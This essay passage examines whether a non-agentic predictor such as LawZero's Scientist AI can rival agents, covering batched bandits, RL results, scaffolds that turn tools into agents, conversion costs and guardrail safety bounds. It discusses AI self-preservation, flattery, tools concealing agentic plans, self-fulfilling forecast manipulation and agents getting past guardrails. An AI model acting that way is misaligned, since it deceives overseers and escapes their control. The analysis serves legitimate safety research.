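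This makes the predictor learn more slowly than an agent that experiments continuously. How much more slowly depends on how often a learner needs to change its plan after seeing new results.

### How few adjustments can be enough

Mathematicians have studied this question with bandit problems, in which a learner has K options with unknown average payoffs and T trials. Its regret is the total payoff it loses compared with choosing the best option every time. In the batched version, the learner divides the trials into M batches and can change its plan only between batches, as in clinical trials that treat patients in groups. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet et al., 2015) analyzes the case of two options, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han et al., 2019) extends the analysis to any number.

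Gao and colleagues use a simple method. In each batch, the learner tries all the remaining options equally often, and at the end it drops those that are clearly worse. In the last batch it uses only the best survivor. They prove that the worst-case regret grows roughly as √K · T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), and that no other method can do much better. For a million trials, leaving out the √K and the logarithmic factors, the formula gives:

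| Batches | Exponent of T | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 1,000 |

A learner that never adjusts does very badly, as Branwen would expect. But with five batches, regret is only about 25% higher than with a million. The number of batches needed grows as log log T, where T is the number of trials. For a million trials, log log T is about 4.3 in base 2. The paper's schedule would pause after roughly 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000 trials. A person could approve the original plan and each of the four revisions, and an ordinary script could run the trials in between.

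The same pattern would apply to the engineer with the failing part, who would need about 1,000 tests in one round, 62 in two rounds, 27 in three, and 10 in ten. Branwen himself gives a similar example. Joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues greatly reduces the longest waits compared with joining one at random, but choosing from three or more adds little.

Four or five rounds are enough only by the worst-case measure, which allows the best two options to be almost equally good. When one option is clearly better, a learner that adjusts after every trial finds it quickly, so batching is a relatively greater disadvantage. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method whose guarantee in this case weakens by a factor of T^(1/M) for T trials in M batches. For a million trials, that factor is about 16 with five batches and 2 with twenty. Around log T batches are then enough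 to match continuous adjustment to within a constant factor, so a million trials would still need only about twenty approvals.

*Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) extends the log log T result to richer problems, in which each option has measurable features and its average payoff is a weighted sum of them. Testing one drug dose, for example, could then give information about other doses.

But the theorem's assumptions exclude a lot of real work. The options must be known in advance and their average payoffs must stay fixed, whereas researchers often invent new options halfway through. Trials must also be independent. In a game of Go or a long debugging session, each move changes which moves are possible next, so a task with a hundred steps may need close to a hundred decisions that nobody could have planned in advance. Regret is also a sum, so one disaster can count the same as many small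 losses. Nobody should approve a batch of about 378,000 trials, like the one in the schedule above, if a single trial could kill someone.

So the theorem is a good answer to Branwen for tasks such as screening chemicals or comparing treatments for a mild illness, where researchers can list the options and run many trials in parallel. It has little bearing on tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

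### What reinforcement learning has added

The best recent evidence on learning from results comes from outcome-based training, which rewards a model for what its outputs achieve, usually through reinforcement learning. In the version used to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, a model tries to solve a math or programming problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers agree that this raises scores but disagree about whether it creates new abilities or draws out ones the model already had.

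Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions by giving them many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to 25 very hard problems that a base model had answered correctly at least once, and for 24 of them they found at least one sound chain of reasoning. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

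RL can make a model more useful even if it creates no new ability in Yue's sense. If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so a test with 256 attempts will usually count the problem as solvable. But the model is useless to someone who can't check the answers, because only two or three of the 256 will be right. Training that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% would make it useful.

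Changing a small share of a model's tokens can produce most of this reliability. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition. The base model solved 10.0% of them on a single attempt, and the RL-trained version solved 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but switched to the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened for about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from RL. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%.

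The base model still wrote 96% of each solution, which seems to strongly support the view that RL draws out existing abilities. A few decisions may account for most of the improvement, but the other 4% came from an RL-trained model, and Zhang and colleagues needed that model to find many of those decisions. When they kept the opening word but used the base model's own first choices at the points of disagreement, the score rose to 14.7%, an improvement about half as large as RL's. They also tried a sampling method that favors answers to which a base model already assigns high probability. It raised scores by 2 to 4 points on an easier benchmark, where RL raised them by 13 or more, and brought no consistent gain on AIME.

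The narrowing that Yue's team found may be avoidable. Given 256 attempts, Zhang's hybrid solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that improves results both with one attempt and with 256. The method finds problems at the edge of what a model can do, gives the model guidance from a teacher, and then uses RL to consolidate what it learned. But the new abilities could easily come from the teacher, since Yue's team had already found that a model can acquire new reasoning patterns through distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's outputs.

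AlphaGo shows that RL can produce new strategies in some settings, but it is an open question whether RL now does so in language models. The models that Yue's and Zhang's teams trained or tested are small by current standards, and most of their tasks are self-contained problems with a single answer to check. Yue's team suggested that much larger training runs, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might produce the new abilities they failed to find. These results therefore can't rule out that RL creates such abilities in today's leading models.

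A model could learn by acting and still be used only as a tool, which further complicates both sides' arguments. AlphaGo played against itself inside a computer, and a program that checks math answers never touches the outside world either. A company could train a model with RL in a sealed environment and then use it only to answer questions. The model wouldn't meet LawZero's standard for a predictor if the training rewarded it for the effects of its answers, because such training might create goals.

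### Whether a predictor has to be weaker

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor wouldn't have to give up any capability, because it would retain everything an ordinary language model learns from the same text. Given the start of a sentence, one could ask it how likely the next word is to be "rain", then "snow", and so on through the vocabulary. Together, these probabilities would be what a language model outputs. They say this should be possible in principle with the same kind of network, data and computing power. They call this an engineering requirement and haven't tested whether current training methods meet it.

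Even if they do, it only follows that the Predictor would match a base model. In Zhang's experiment, that would mean solving 10% of the problems instead of 19%. To compete with today's reasoning models, a Predictor needs to get what RL adds in some other way.

The Explainer, which proposes intermediate steps for the Predictor to judge, might be one. Bengio and colleagues would also allow a component that learns which searches or calculations to run, as long as its success is measured only by the accuracy of the prediction, not by effects in the world. Learning by trial and error which steps lead to accurate predictions is fairly close to what RL does with math problems, so a predictor could plausibly recover part of the gain, though nobody knows how much.

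Bengio is more optimistic than that. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, he told Robert Wiblin that Scientist AI might reason better than current models, because a model that has learned the causal structure of the world should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing heavily in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand the idea because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also said they were so focused on keeping up with each other that they only considered small changes to their existing methods.

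The first explanation has weakened since LawZero published the theory in July. The second is believable for the leading companies, which could fall behind if they moved staff to a method that failed. It is less convincing for companies already behind, and Wiblin suggested that one of them might gamble on something different. Bengio found this plausible, but neither had a particular company in mind. Still, companies neglect plenty of good ideas, so their lack of interest is much weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

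According to Wiblin's summary, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the Scientist AI method and compare them with normal models of the same size, trained on the same data. It also wants to adapt existing open models, which would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantees. The organization had raised about $35 million by then, while a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. In November 2026, the research list on LawZero's website had no results from the comparison, but it also didn't include the July paper, so it may have been out of date.

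### A comparison that would settle it

A useful experiment would compare three models of the same size, trained on the same data with the same total computing power. The first would be a base model trained only on text, the second would use part of its computing power for RL, and the third would be a Predictor with an Explainer. The RL-trained model is necessary because a Predictor that matched the base model would show only that Bengio's argument about next-word prediction works in practice.

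The researchers would need to count the computing power used to answer questions as well as to train the models, since an Explainer that tries hundreds of arguments per question could make a weak Predictor look strong. They should also report success rates for one attempt and for many. If the Predictor did as well as the RL-trained model on the first attempt, that would seriously weaken Branwen's claim about intelligence, at least for problems that a system can solve by thinking. If the Predictor matched the RL-trained model only after hundreds of attempts, it would have the knowledge but lack the reliability that users pay for.

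A second test would isolate the value of experiments. Researchers could build simulated worlds with hidden confounders and test how well three systems predict the effects of interventions. One copy of the Predictor would see only records of past events, another would propose five rounds of experiments for a person to approve, and an agent could experiment freely. Some worlds should fit the assumptions of the bandit theorem, and in others each experiment should change what is possible next. The five-round Predictor ought to come close to the agent in the first kind of world. In the second kind, the gap between them would show how much a learner loses by waiting for permission.

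Researchers would have to repeat both tests with larger models. Branwen admits that agents can be more expensive to train, and he expects their advantage to grow with more computing power and harder tasks. Equal results from two small models would therefore not refute him, but if the agents' advantage stayed the same or shrank as the models grew, that would be strong evidence against his view.

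## How a tool is turned into an agent from outside

Even if a predictor could reason as well as an agent, it might not stay a predictor for long, because someone can build an agent around it with a short script, without changing the model.

### The loop

Suppose an online shop shows its prices in the wrong currency, and its owner has a chat model that can only reply with text. A programmer can write a scaffold that works like this:

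1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of permitted commands, and the question of which command to run next.
2. The model replies with a command, such as a search of the shop's code for the word "currency".
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to a record of everything so far.
4. It sends the model the whole record and asks again.
5. It stops when the model replies that the job is done, or when it reaches a limit on steps.

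Real scaffolds can be almost this simple. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, used one called SWE-agent, which let a model view and edit files, run commands and submit the finished work, for at most 115 steps. They note that a model must reliably write its commands in the format the scaffold expects. A model that can't do this won't work as an agent, even if it is capable in other ways.

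Karnofsky's tool and agent differed only in whether their second instruction was to display or to execute, and the loop executes repeatedly. Even if the model has no goal, the scaffold repeats the same goal in every question. The model doesn't need a memory either, because the scaffold can paste the full history into each query. This works even with Bengio and colleagues' Predictor, which stores nothing between queries. They count that as a safeguard because it makes it harder for the Predictor to carry out a long strategy of its own.

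A safety claim about a model alone is weak because it leaves out the software that acts on the model's answers. A tester could ask a model ten thousand questions, find every answer honest, and correctly conclude that it has no goals. But the tester still wouldn't know what happens when a script turns those answers into bank transfers. That depends on which commands the script can run, when it stops, and who checks it, and the model's developer may not know any of this.

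### Whether a tool would recommend it

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might itself propose being turned into an agent. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have, which include the tool itself. The tool may be smarter than anyone on the staff, so for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This plan would be better still if the tool were smarter. The step might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated project that produces an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong added that a tool with the wrong preferences might conceal that the plan would make it an agent.

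One reader objected that a tool told to do a limited job and stop would stop. Another commenter pointed out that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan to turn it into an agent. Someone replying in the same discussion admitted that this is a toy example and that the real question is how far it generalizes.

The main answer to Armstrong is that a system scored only on truth doesn't choose its answers for their effects. LawZero's rules even forbid developers from choosing one version of a Predictor over another because of what happened after people used its answers. Training therefore wouldn't reward a Predictor for nudging people toward building an agent, though whether goals could arise anyway is a separate question.

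Armstrong's argument also works without concealment, when the system is completely honest. Imagine a manager who asks a Predictor how likely the company is to collect most of its overdue invoices this month under three plans. It gives 40% if the staff phone the customers, 55% if the company hires a collection agency, and 80% if a scaffold lets the Predictor run the email account. All three numbers may be accurate, and a manager who picks the plan with the highest one turns the Predictor into an agent. Here the manager proposed that plan, and the Predictor only estimated its chance of success. Karnofsky's tool, which searches for plans, could have found it without the manager suggesting it.

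Accuracy also doesn't always determine a single answer. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, but a prediction that the bank will survive could be just as accurate. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose between such self-fulfilling predictions, using explicit criteria in code that people can audit. The answer is still chosen partly for its effects.

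People probably won't wait for a tool to suggest any of this. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* asked how to stop people from making a tool a little more agentic each time it seemed like a good idea. The answer depends partly on the resources each change takes.

### What conversion costs

Conversion cost is the extra money, data and skill needed to turn a tool into a competent agent, as a share of the cost of building the tool. If a predictor costs $100 million to build and another $1 million to turn into a competent agent, the conversion cost is 1%. At that price, anyone who can afford to build the tool can afford to convert it, and so can many people who only have a copy. If the conversion cost were 80%, having the tool would save little over building an agent from scratch.

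The definition needs the word "competent" because the loop alone turns almost any model into some kind of agent. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces today's agents to projects such as ReAct and AutoGPT. In 2022, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, ReAct had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. In 2023, AutoGPT used GPT-4 to split a goal into subtasks and work through them by itself.

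How well such a loop works depends heavily on the model inside it. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists results for several models in the same small scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 9.0%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 26.0%, OpenAI's o3 58.4%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 74.2%.

Training can close some of this gap. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) explains that the usual method since 2023 has been imitation, in which developers train a model on complete records of a strong agent doing a set of tasks. Xiao and colleagues used 78 such records to raise the score of GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, from 45.1% to 73.5% on the AgencyBench test. Training the same model on 10,000 records from another collection raised its score to only 47.8%.

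The 78 examples did not turn a tool into an agent. GLM-4.5's developers had already built it for agentic work, and it called tools successfully about 90% of the time. The project also relied on a stronger agent, OpenAI's GPT-5, which produced the records used for training with help from four PhD students. The gains were narrow as well. On seven other tests, the average score rose by about three points with the command-line software used in training and by about one point without it. The training may also have been unusually close to the test, since the paper's sample query asks for a Gomoku game in five stages and one of AgencyBench's ten tasks is to build a Gomoku game.

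A later project, *daVinci-Agency* (2026), did not use a stronger agent, but the model it trained, GLM-4.6, was also already an agent. GLM-4.6 produced its own training records by working through chains of related changes to real software, and it graded the results. Training it on 239 of these records, which averaged 116 tool calls each, improved its score on a test of long tasks by 47%.

The best figures in dollars come from Shen and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. They started with Qwen 3-32B, which solved 24.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Training it on records from GLM-4.6 raised that to 49.5%. They estimate that it costs $2,000 to beat earlier fully open agents and $9,000 to match a strong commercial model of similar size, including the cost of making the records. If the original model had cost $5 million to train, $9,000 would be 0.18% of that. The core team was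 one researcher and two engineers. Dettmers (2026), one of the advisers, describes earlier work that took a model with 8 billion parameters from 0% to 24%.

The closest example of turning a pure predictor into an agent is an experiment with old text. The project talkie-lm trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, so it should have known nothing about computers. To make *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, then trained it on 100,000 records of an agent fixing software. The resulting model solved about 20 of 446 real problems (4.48%). A twin that had started from modern web text solved 5.75%.

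In *mini-coder*, Dominguez used 400,000 similar records, totaling about 5.5 billion tokens. If its records had the same average length, the old-books model would have been trained on about 1.4 billion tokens of agent records, roughly half a percent of the amount in its original training. That was enough to make it an agent, but a very poor one. Turning a weak model into a useful agent could therefore take far more training, or might not be possible with any amount.

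Other results also suggest that good agents need more than a few examples. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that training on agent records alone made an agent worse at following instructions, and that adding general examples fixed this. In *Youtu-LLM* (2025), scores rose with the logarithm of the amount of agent data, so if going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens adds five points, the next five would take 100 billion tokens in total.

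Shen and colleagues say that imitation mostly limits a model to the level of the agent it copies. When no better agent exists to copy, progress may therefore require reinforcement learning, which they estimate costs 26 times as much for the same performance. This would protect the first predictor to become smarter than every existing agent, at least for a while, but a predictor released today would have plenty of agents to copy.

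AI can't yet supply all of the skill needed to build an agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents to a specification and tested the results on new cases. The best averaged 19.1 when building from scratch and 31.6 when modifying an existing agent. The coding agents often delivered software that looked complete but didn't work. These low scores matter less than they seem to, because one skilled person can publish a scaffold that thousands of others use.

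### Open weights, hosted models and bare probabilities

People can turn a model into an agent much more freely if its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. They can train it on records of agents at work, put it in any scaffold and remove any guardrail, and the developer cannot take the model back. With hosted access, the developer runs the model and users send it questions. Users can still build a basic loop, which needs only questions and answers, but the developer can watch for loops, limit queries or close an account.

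Outsiders can retrain hosted models too, if the developer allows it. *Agentic Coding Strides Forward* describes Genie, an early coding agent that the London startup Cosine made from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cosine used a retrained version of the model in a loop that retrieved information, planned, wrote code and ran it. OpenAI could have stopped this conversion by refusing to offer retraining or by setting conditions on it.

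In 2026 it became easier to do without such permission. In January, Shen and colleagues released their agent, code, 200,000 training records and software for using the agent inside Claude Code. They estimate that GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model that did slightly better than theirs, runs on eight high-end GPUs, or two if compressed. By April, *SWE-TRACE* had trained a model with 30 billion parameters to solve 63.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, more than o3, one of OpenAI's leading models of 2025, solved in the same scaffold. It is hard to know how many people run agents on their own machines, because no company processes their queries. Download counts don't help much, since one copy might serve a whole firm and another might never run.

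All of these models write text, so they can reply with a command. A predictor that returns only probabilities can't, which makes the loop more awkward but still possible. A scaffold could have a cheap chat model suggest ten commands, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to lead to success, and run the one with the highest estimate. The chat model would only word the commands, so the judgment would come from the Predictor.

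A scaffold could also work without the chat model. It could ask the Predictor how likely it is that the first word of the command a skilled engineer would type is in the first half of the dictionary, choose a half at random using that probability, and keep halving until one word is left. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this takes about 16 questions per word, or 320 for a command of 20 words. The agent would be slow and expensive to run, but it might still cost less than an engineer's time. Restricting the Predictor to probabilities is therefore much less effective at preventing its use as an agent than it sounds, unless the developer also limits how many questions people can ask.

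### Building the agent on purpose

LawZero plans to handle the conversion from tool to agent itself. Its design already puts any actions in auditable code behind a guardrail, and in the April 2026 interview Bengio told Wiblin that the Predictor could become the basis of an agent after first serving as a guardrail.

As a guardrail, the Predictor only has to estimate how much an action would raise the chance of a specified harm. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the harm happens and the chance that it doesn't, and block any action whose increase reaches a threshold. In a loop, small risks can add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and an agent takes 200 steps that each raise the log-odds by 0.02. Every step passes, but if the increases add, the total is 4, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 55 and turns a risk of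 0.1% into about 5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of a whole run as a further condition that someone must check or assume, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the steps.

To make an agent, a scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability that each action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, then carry out the action with the highest probability. This rule can favor a more dangerous action. Suppose one action has a 99% chance of success and a 95% chance of being safe, while another has 90% and 99.9%. If success and safety are independent, the first action scores 94% and the second 90%, so the agent picks the first, even though it is 50 times as likely to do harm. The design therefore still needs a separate limit on harm.

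Using the Predictor as an agent would also expose more of its errors than using it as a guardrail does. If the Predictor wrongly rates one harmful action in 10,000 as safe, a guardrail that checks ordinary proposals will seldom encounter such an error. An agent that searches a million possible actions for the highest score is much more likely to find one. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, using the same model as agent and guardrail would remove the contest between them. That may help against an agent trained to get past its guardrail, but a search can find errors even if no part of the system is trying to exploit them.

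Bengio said the mathematics behind the Predictor could give such an agent the same kind of safety guarantees if developers train it in a modified way. But the July paper leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor out of scope, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as current research.

In one way, LawZero's long-term plan concedes the pessimists' point. Bengio told Wiblin that the world is demanding and building agents, and that he could have explained his idea better by focusing less on systems that don't act. The plan doesn't support the hope that non-agentic AI would make agents unnecessary. The whole system would fail the second test of viability, staying non-agentic, because its makers intend it to act.

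But the plan now requires the Predictor, rather than the whole system, to stay non-agentic. If the Predictor has no goals, everything the agent pursues comes from instructions that people can read, change or delete. That would be a big improvement on an agent whose goals emerged in training and can't be inspected, but it wouldn't stop someone from writing worse instructions. Bengio acknowledged that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself, and he thinks preventing this requires international agreements as well as technical work.

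This gives LawZero reasons both for and against wanting the Predictor to be easy to turn into an agent. The easier it is to build a good agent on the Predictor, the better LawZero's own agent can compete, but the easier it also is for someone with a copy to build one without the guardrail. Publishing the weights would therefore be much riskier than offering hosted access.

### Measuring conversion costs

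The most useful evidence would be measurements of how much effort it takes to turn predictors at several levels of capability into agents. Xiao and colleagues provide a hint. They trained two models on the same 78 records, and the smaller one, with 106 billion parameters, gained 17 points on AgencyBench, while the larger one gained 28. If this pattern held for predictors, converting them would take less effort as they improved. But the study covered only two models, both already agents, so it can't establish that.

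LawZero or an independent group could train Predictors of four or five sizes and give outside teams budgets of 0.1%, 1% and 10% of each one's training cost to turn it into an agent. A team would succeed if its agent scored at least 90% as well as one another team built in the usual way for the same total cost. Only some teams should be allowed to copy existing agents, which would show how much of the low cost depends on having an agent to copy. Some should get the weights, and others only probabilities from a hosted model with its guardrail on. The tasks would have to be new and run in a sealed environment.

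If the budget needed to turn Predictors into agents fell from 10% to 0.1% as the Predictors grew, a developer couldn't rely on the design to keep them non-agentic and would have to control who had access. If it stayed above 10% at every size, even for teams that had the weights and could copy existing agents, pessimists would have to explain why people would convert Predictors instead of building agents. LawZero would then also find it harder to turn its own Predictor into an agent that people would choose over other agents.

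## Whether goals can arise inside a predictor

A goal that formed inside a model during training would be much harder to find than one written into a scaffold, and it could influence answers even if nobody had built a loop around the model. It would show up in practice as steering, which here means choosing an answer for its effects, whether or not the answer is accurate.

A model trained to predict could come to steer outcomes in at least four ways. It could imitate people who have goals, its developers could add training that rewards outcomes, training could accidentally produce a goal-seeking process inside it, or its predictions could change the things they predict. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

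### Imitation, reward and accident

People write with goals in mind, so a model that learns to predict text also learns how people pursue goals. Suppose its training data includes thousands of emails in which employees argue for keeping their jobs. If a user tells the model that it is an assistant about to be replaced, the most likely continuation may be an argument for keeping it. The model would only be continuing a familiar kind of text, which doesn't require any concern for its own survival.

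Outcome-based training is a more direct route to goals, since it rewards results however the model got them. In his September 2026 post on misbehaving agents, Bengio suggests that imitation and reward together explain much of the misbehavior. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning to reward private reasoning that ends in a correct answer, actions that complete a task, and responses that human raters approve of. After training, the model keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming.

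Bengio traces flattery to training on human approval, because people often rate a pleasing answer above a true one. In his account, self-preservation can arise without being directly rewarded, since it helps with almost any goal, and imitation may strengthen it because human writing is full of people trying to survive. He presents these ideas as hypotheses, and he thinks the misbehavior could become more severe as AI improves unless developers change how they train it. If he is right, a model trained without reinforcement learning would lack most of these causes, but it would still have learned by imitating human writing.

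A predictor might also contain an inner optimizer, a search process that training produces although nobody designed it. For example, a network can probably predict strong chess players better if it can search for good moves itself. Searching for moves on an imagined board is harmless, but a similar process could start choosing the network's own answers for their effects on the world, while the network still answers accurately during training. Training on accuracy wouldn't reward this, but it might not penalize it.

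### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction can also influence what happens without any goal behind it. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is 50% or higher, many of them withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. A forecast of 20% would be wrong, because the chance would then be 5%. But 5% and 90% are both accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the AI gives the forecast that keeps depositors calm or the one that makes a run likely. Such self-consistent forecasts are called fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a smoother version of the example with three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%.

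A forecaster that maximizes its expected score will choose whichever outcome is easier to predict. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens (1 for a run, 0 for none), so an accurate forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). The penalty is 0.0475 for a forecast of 5% and 0.09 for a forecast of 90%, so this forecaster would keep depositors calm. But if a calm forecast left a 20% chance of a run and an alarming one led to a 98% chance, the penalties would be 0.16 and about 0.02, and the forecaster would set off the run. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who has to predict the World Cup and can be right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly.

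A predictor can even maximize its score by publishing a false forecast. Suppose the chance of a run is 20% plus half of the published forecast. Only a forecast of 40% is then accurate, and its expected penalty is 0.24. Publishing 0% lowers the expected penalty to 0.20, even though the real chance is then 20%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, the kind that normally gives honest forecasts the best expected score. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a fixed point, a forecast that is accurate once published. They show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also gives a simple class of rules that removes the incentive for manipulation on yes-or-no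 questions.

These results are about a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. Training on past events doesn't reward that, because no forecast can change whether a bank failed in 2008. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that repeatedly retraining a model on what happened after its last forecast tends to produce forecasts at or near fixed points, but doesn't guarantee a good one. In the newspaper's case, a model that starts at 30% will learn to forecast 5%, and one that starts at 60% will learn to forecast 90%. Something still has to choose between them, which is why LawZero's design has the scaffold do so.

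### LawZero's argument

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues first deal with imitation by recording most text as claims by particular people instead of as facts. When the Explainer proposes explanations for a recorded claim, it must always include the possibility that the claim is true. If forty websites write that a compound cures headaches, whether it does could help explain all forty records. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate whether claims are true even when nobody in the data has verified them. Users can ask whether X is true or whether a certain person would say X, and the answers can differ.

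The researchers then want to train the Predictor toward a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting guess (the prior) and the data. If two explanations are equally likely at first, and one makes the observed data four times as probable as the other does, the posterior gives the first 80% and the second 20%. The training penalty must reach zero only when every answer matches the posterior. The prior and data determine a single posterior, so a perfectly trained Predictor could not choose its answers for their effects. It could still be wrong if the data were misleading.

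Consequence invariance is LawZero's rule that nothing in training may depend on the actual or expected effects of the Predictor's answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. This matters because *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* had questioned how an AI that can't model itself could predict the world, and another critic of the 2025 design pointed out that ignoring the effects of its own words would make the AI less accurate. In the 2026 version, a scaffold can query the Predictor for the probability of a bank run if the newspaper publishes a 90% forecast. People may later add the observed outcome to the data for a new training run, but it can't influence the current one.

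Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Roughly, if the prior and the past make two futures equally likely, swapping them must make no difference to training. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a Predictor could push the number toward +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below +10 and 25% whenever it is above. A Predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't do this, because if it pushes the number up from +5, it must push it down from −5. It could still hold the number near zero, so the rule doesn't exclude every kind of steering.

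The guardrail makes a harmful plan harder to carry out. It relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate the harm of every answer its plan needed to get past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues expect such a coordinated pattern of errors to be extremely rare, and they express this expectation as an inequality in their safety bound.

The bound comes from sorting all possible Predictors into bands of similar training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the bound is 100%,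 which is uninformative.

The inequality is easy to prove, so the argument depends on the sizes of R and C. Bengio and colleagues use a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to suggest how small R might be. Severely harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, one in 10^20,000 Predictors makes all of them. They expect C to be modest because the training contains no signal about consequences, so it could favor dangerous Predictors only by coincidence.

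### What the bound rests on

Much of the design is still a specification. This was the state of its main parts in July 2026:

| Part | What has to hold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the data | Software separates claims from facts with few errors | Requirements, but no finished algorithm |
| Meaning | "X is true" means what people mean by it, even in fields where the data are mostly claims | Assumption that needs testing |
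| Training target | The penalty is zero only at the posterior, and training gets close to it | Requirement; accuracy results assume ample data and computing power |
| Consequence invariance | No signal from the effects of answers reaches the training | Requirement that is hard to check from behavior |
| Guardrail | Many acceptable answers don't add up to serious harm | Assumption to check for each use |
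| Safety bound | R and C are small | Informal arguments, no measurements |

The bound doesn't cover unintentional errors, misuse, agents built on the Predictor, or groups of Predictors that interact. It also doesn't cover cases where someone selected the data to make an accurate model harmful. Because it measures harm using the posterior's probabilities, it doesn't protect against dangers that the data give no sign of.

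The estimate of R looks like the weakest part. The chatbot calculation treats 10,000 errors as independent, but a goal would make them happen together. Suppose one Predictor in 100,000 had an internal feature that lowered its harm estimate whenever this chatbot was talking. That feature could cause all 10,000 errors, and R would be about one in 100,000.

Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem itself doesn't assume independence. They also admit in an appendix that their argument for a small R could fail if a network can vary in ways that produce dangerous errors without changing its loss much. Their main protection is to require enough training questions about harm that a Predictor that kept getting them wrong would have a higher loss. That should work for harms that come up often in training, but errors about rare harms would hardly affect the loss.

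They also offer a simpler result for people who doubt the bound. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result does not cover a Predictor whose training stopped earlier, as all real training does.

### Between predicting and acting

Other objections concern LawZero's distinction between predicting and acting. The reader who compared grading chess moves with playing them argued more broadly that any language model can be described as merely predicting words, so describing a system that way does little to show whether it also acts. The same reader expected a very capable predictor to form hypotheses about itself, and thought that mismatches between its picture of the world and reality could work like persistent goals, even if the predictor never lied.

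The best reply in that LessWrong discussion was that an accurate system's answers don't depend on what people will do with them. Suppose someone always plays the move that a chess grader rates worst. A grader trained for accuracy will give the same grades as before, and the person will lose. A system trained to make that person win would learn to reverse its grades. The two systems could look identical in ordinary use, but only the second adjusts its outputs to bring about a result. The reply excluded self-fulfilling predictions, where accuracy doesn't determine the answer.

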